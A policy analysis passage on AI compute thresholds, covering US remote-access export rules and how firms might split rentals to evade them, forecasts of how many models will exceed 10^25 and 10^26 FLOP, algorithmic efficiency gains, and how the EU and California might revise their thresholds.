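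The new user rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. But the same chips can train a language model at night, and an inspector couldn't tell the difference by counting them. As with an exemption for safety training, someone has to check the purpose of each job.

Customers can also divide their rentals. A Chinese firm could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,500 in total, with every centre just under 12 million TPP. BIS partly anticipated this by adding together "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A firm that kept the ten sites separate would avoid that provision but would find it much harder to train one large model. It could still easily use them for ten smaller training runs, or to run thousands of copies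 of a finished model. If the firm secretly connected the sites with its own software, they might count as linked, although none of the ten operators would know.

The rule therefore depends heavily on identity checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Katten adds that if the data centre won't supply this information, the law presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The rule also covers go-betweens, such as a Singapore consultancy that rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese client.

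Such checks are affordable at this scale. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, a customer renting 758 H100s pays about 13 million dollars a year, and a data centre can reasonably spend a few thousand dollars to identify them. Applying the same checks to every student who rents one chip for a weekend would cost far more relative to the risk.

A cloud provider can't see how much compute its customers rent from other providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would work well within one cloud company. To catch a firm that rents from ten, all ten would have to send their totals to a common registry and recognise the same owner behind ten different company names.

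Even a perfect registry would identify only the customers and owners in its records. A new company in Singapore with local directors and no visible Chinese shareholder could pass every check, train a model for a year, and then send the parameters to Shenzhen as a file that fits on a few hard drives.

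## How a fixed threshold changes meaning as the technology moves

The American limit on remote access now equals about 758 H100s, and it will equal fewer chips as Nvidia sells faster ones. Fixed thresholds for training compute also change meaning over time. More models cross them as developers spend more on training, which makes the regulator's list longer. Developers' methods also improve, so a model trained with the same amount of compute becomes more capable, and models just below the threshold become more worrying.

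### How many models will cross

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from a faster trend, in which the largest training runs have grown about 4.6-fold a year. David Sacks's objection that a 10^25 threshold would eventually reach start-ups rests on this kind of growth.

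In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the total computing power used for AI worldwide. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year, and another researcher's forecast suggested 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produces a weighted average of about 4.1-fold.

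They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to serving customers, experiments and other work. They divided the training compute among models according to past patterns. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% into models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size.

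The number of models close to the largest in training compute depends on what share of the year's total the largest run uses. At most two developers can do a run that big if it uses half the total, compared with 20 if it uses 5%. Kumar and Manning drew this share from a range of 5% to 50%, varied their other assumptions too, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The counts are cumulative, so they include models from earlier years.

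| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Every actual count from 2020 through 2023 fell inside the method's interval for that year. This is weaker support than the paper suggests, because the method was fitted to data from 2017 to 2023. The 3.4-fold growth rate is also debatable, because it assumes that the share of AI chips in use for this work grows by half every year. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it could grow that fast for the four years to 2028 only if it started below 20%.

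Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The median rises to over 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 is fairly close to Epoch AI's 2027 median, but both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they would share any errors in it.

### Why nobody has an exact count

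Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP. The latest version has 33 entries, plus 22 models that might belong there. It includes nothing released after about the middle of 2025, so it can't test the forecast for 2026, and the fairest comparison is with the forecast for the end of 2025. The 33 entries are near the bottom of that forecast's range of 32 to 64, and all 55 models would be above its median.

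Much of the uncertainty comes from closed models, whose developers often publish neither the models' size nor the amount of training data. For some of these, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It plots the scores of models with known compute against that compute, then reads off how much compute would normally produce the closed model's scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

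An error that size matters near a threshold. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gives 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it over the EU's threshold. The method makes the same mistake with one of Meta's Llama 3 models. Eight of the 33 entries have no compute figure. Epoch AI includes them because they perform well and their developers own enough hardware.

Counts also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI's projections cover only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. This filter matters much less near the frontier, where almost every model is expensive enough to qualify.

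Missing figures reduce the counts further. In 2023, developers released 70 notable base models, but Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44. The charts in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* leave out models for which it has no estimate. No public count includes models that companies never announce.

Epoch AI treats versions built on the same large training run as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A law that counted every version on sale would cover many more models. But the forecasts also include models that a Chinese company offers only in China, and the EU's rules don't apply to those.

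### What the same compute buys later

Suppose better methods triple what developers get from each operation every year. After three years, 10^25 FLOP would do what 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP did at the start. A model exactly at the EU's threshold would then be as capable as one trained three years earlier with compute well above the American states' threshold.

The threefold example is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range and the threefold example to the EU's threshold.

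| Time for the required compute to halve | Yearly gain | What 10^25 FLOP is worth after three years | Compute that then matches the original 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.5 × 10^27 | 6.8 × 10^22 |

After only three years, the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 25. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their figures leave out most of the gains from post-training.

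Some comparisons suggest much faster progress. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that some models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. Training a model that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That would be an efficiency gain of more than ninefold a year. This figure probably overstates general progress, because a small model can match a large one on a few popular tests and still be worse at most other things. The small model may also have learned from a larger teacher model whose compute is missing from the comparison.

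### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, although it was clearly more capable. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI got better results by doing more post-training on a smaller model than by making the base model larger again.

If GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, ranking models by training compute puts GPT-5 lower even though it is the stronger model. Any threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so both models would have been below the American state laws' threshold of 10^26. OpenAI would have had no duties under those laws unless it had trained another model above that threshold.

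The case is weaker evidence against using compute as a rough filter. GPT-5 was very likely above 10^25, so the EU's threshold would have covered both it and GPT-4.5. The comparison also involves only two models, and their compute figures are estimates. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-4.5 as low-precision, and an error of the usual size in either figure could reverse the models' order by compute.

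Inferring a model's compute from its ability also becomes less reliable. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.1 as above 10^25 operations partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 shows how that reasoning can fail. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, in case the developer underreported it. GPT-5 might well have prompted such an investigation even if OpenAI had declared every operation. That would be tolerable if the regulator treated the mismatch as a reason to ask questions and not as proof of cheating.

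### Raising the threshold or lowering it

Two regulators could both set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same year, the first to examine every model that reaches a fixed level of ability and the second to examine the leading models. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, while the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year. To serve the same aims after three years, the first regulator would have to lower its threshold to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the second would have to raise its threshold to about 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2,600 times the first.

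Tracking a fixed ability makes sense if the worry is a particular kind of harm. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent doesn't become safer because a better model exists. But the lower threshold soon covers many developers. At Heim and Koessler's rate, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $260,000, which a small company or a university could afford. On the fastest estimate in the table, the threshold would fall below 10^23 FLOP, the level below which the EU doesn't normally consider a model general-purpose.

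Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of ability. A regulator who does this sees new abilities when they first appear, but stops examining models with those abilities once the abilities become common.

Raising a compute threshold over time is acceptable if society has adapted in the meantime. Erben and colleagues note that a model may become less dangerous as people build defences, some of which may use AI. Software companies, for example, can use a model that finds security flaws to fix their products before attackers exploit them. But hospitals with old equipment may need years to install the fixes, and defences against a new biological weapon would probably take longer still. A single compute threshold can't rise at a different rate for each risk.

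Regulators' capacity is a more practical reason to raise a threshold. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Kumar and Manning's median forecast adds 32 models above 10^25 FLOP during 2026, which leaves about one person for each new model and nobody for the 45 older ones. A threshold of 10^26 would add 17 models, or about two people for each. (Some of these models won't be on sale in Europe.)

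Staff numbers don't indicate which models are dangerous, though. A government that raises the threshold because it has too few evaluators is choosing which risks to examine based on its budget. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could instead hire more staff and lighten the duties on less risky models.

### Four ways to keep a threshold current

The simplest remedy is to review the threshold regularly. Erben and colleagues recommend checking twice a year how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how efficient training has become. They acknowledge that the experiments needed to measure efficiency are extremely expensive and ask whether the authorities could fund some. Regulators can weigh all the considerations above in a review, but the process leaves room for lobbying and delay.

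A relative threshold, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run, moves without a new decision each time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals from 6 to 35. A threshold at about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8.

Developers need to know the rule before they start training. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that sets the threshold every three months, using the largest model known at the start of the period. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the threshold would rise by almost half each quarter. Training often takes longer than a quarter, so a model could be covered when training began and exempt when it finished. Fixing the threshold for each run on the day the run starts would avoid this.

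Regulators could also cover the top 10 or 20 models. This keeps their workload steady, but a developer can't know its rank in advance, because the rank depends on what competitors release. A company with ten versions of one model might fill half the list, so regulators would need to define what counts as a separate model. They would also need to decide whether the model in 20th place stops being covered when someone releases a better one.

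The $100 million cost condition in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have automatically raised the effective compute threshold as computing got cheaper because, as Ball explains, the same money would buy more operations. At Heim and Koessler's rate, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and it would buy twice as many if the price halved. The adjustment doesn't stop the number of covered models from growing when developers have bigger budgets, and it makes the problem of efficient models worse.

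### A leader that hides, and a firm one step behind

A relative threshold depends on the largest run that regulators know about. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a compute estimate. The largest estimate is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3, and a threshold at a tenth of that would have covered six of the 25.

If xAI had kept Grok-3 secret, the largest known run would have been Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at about 1.5 × 10^26, and the threshold would have fallen to 1.5 × 10^25. It would then have covered thirteen more models, including the original GPT-4, but missed Grok-3, the largest. A top-ten list would have changed much less, since removing Grok-3 would have added only the eleventh-largest model.

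The opposite problem would arise if one company announced a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold would jump to 5 × 10^26, and every other model on the list would become exempt without being any safer. A company could also exaggerate its compute to exempt its older models. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the trend among leading models instead of one run, which would reduce both problems. A fixed ceiling on the threshold would also limit how far a single announcement could raise it.

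A company that deliberately stays behind is harder to deal with. Suppose it always trains with 9% as much compute as the leader, just below the threshold of a tenth. Its training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, like the leader's, with the same threefold annual gain in efficiency. It will match the leader's present ability in about 11 months without ever being covered. Using the range of efficiency estimates above, the delay is 9 to 14 months.

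Such a company loses little by staying there, since it also saves over 90% of the leader's training costs. Real followers may be even closer to the leader in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that models with downloadable parameters were 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

So a relative threshold gives society a bit less than a year to prepare for whatever regulators find in the leading model. If that isn't long enough, regulators also need a way to cover the developers behind the leader. They could require a specific test from any developer likely to develop the same dangerous ability next, or use a power like the European Commission's to designate models below the threshold.

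### The EU's long review

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that tracks ability, while cheaper computing brings more models over the threshold, which can be a reason to raise it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the text as a whole fits better with raising the number.

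Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 in 2025. They thought 10^25 covered too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They also thought it was acceptable for the threshold to miss some models, because the Commission can designate those separately.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The only European developer on Epoch AI's list is the French company Mistral, whose two models took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt both. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who did not share the governments' interest in local companies, also favoured revising the threshold, along with a way to rebut the presumption.

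The Commission can make the change through a delegated act, without reopening the law. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This order is unfortunate because a higher threshold would make the Commission rely more on those criteria to catch efficient models.

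By April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, despite pressure from experts and governments. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models might pass it in the following months. The July amendments to the Act left the threshold at 10^25, where it remained in early October, two months after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

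Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help the Commission for a while. Only two models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above that level, and the estimate for one of them, Claude Opus 4, is speculative. But on Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 81 models will be above 10^26 by the end of 2028, slightly more than the 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026. The tenfold increase would therefore delay growth in the number of models above the threshold by about two years.

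### California's yearly advice

California's Department of Technology must give its first yearly advice on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. Under the law, these definitions should apply to models and developers at the frontier, so they need to change as the frontier moves. As training runs grow, the obvious recommendation will be to raise the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass any change to the threshold. That makes a quiet concession to industry less likely, but it could leave the threshold in place for years after the department has called it outdated. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, and unless they also amended their laws, a developer could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

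Each increase in the threshold would also move it further from the smaller companies and less advanced models that the legislature warned about in SB 53's findings. To cover them, the legislature would need a second test based on something other than the size of the training run.
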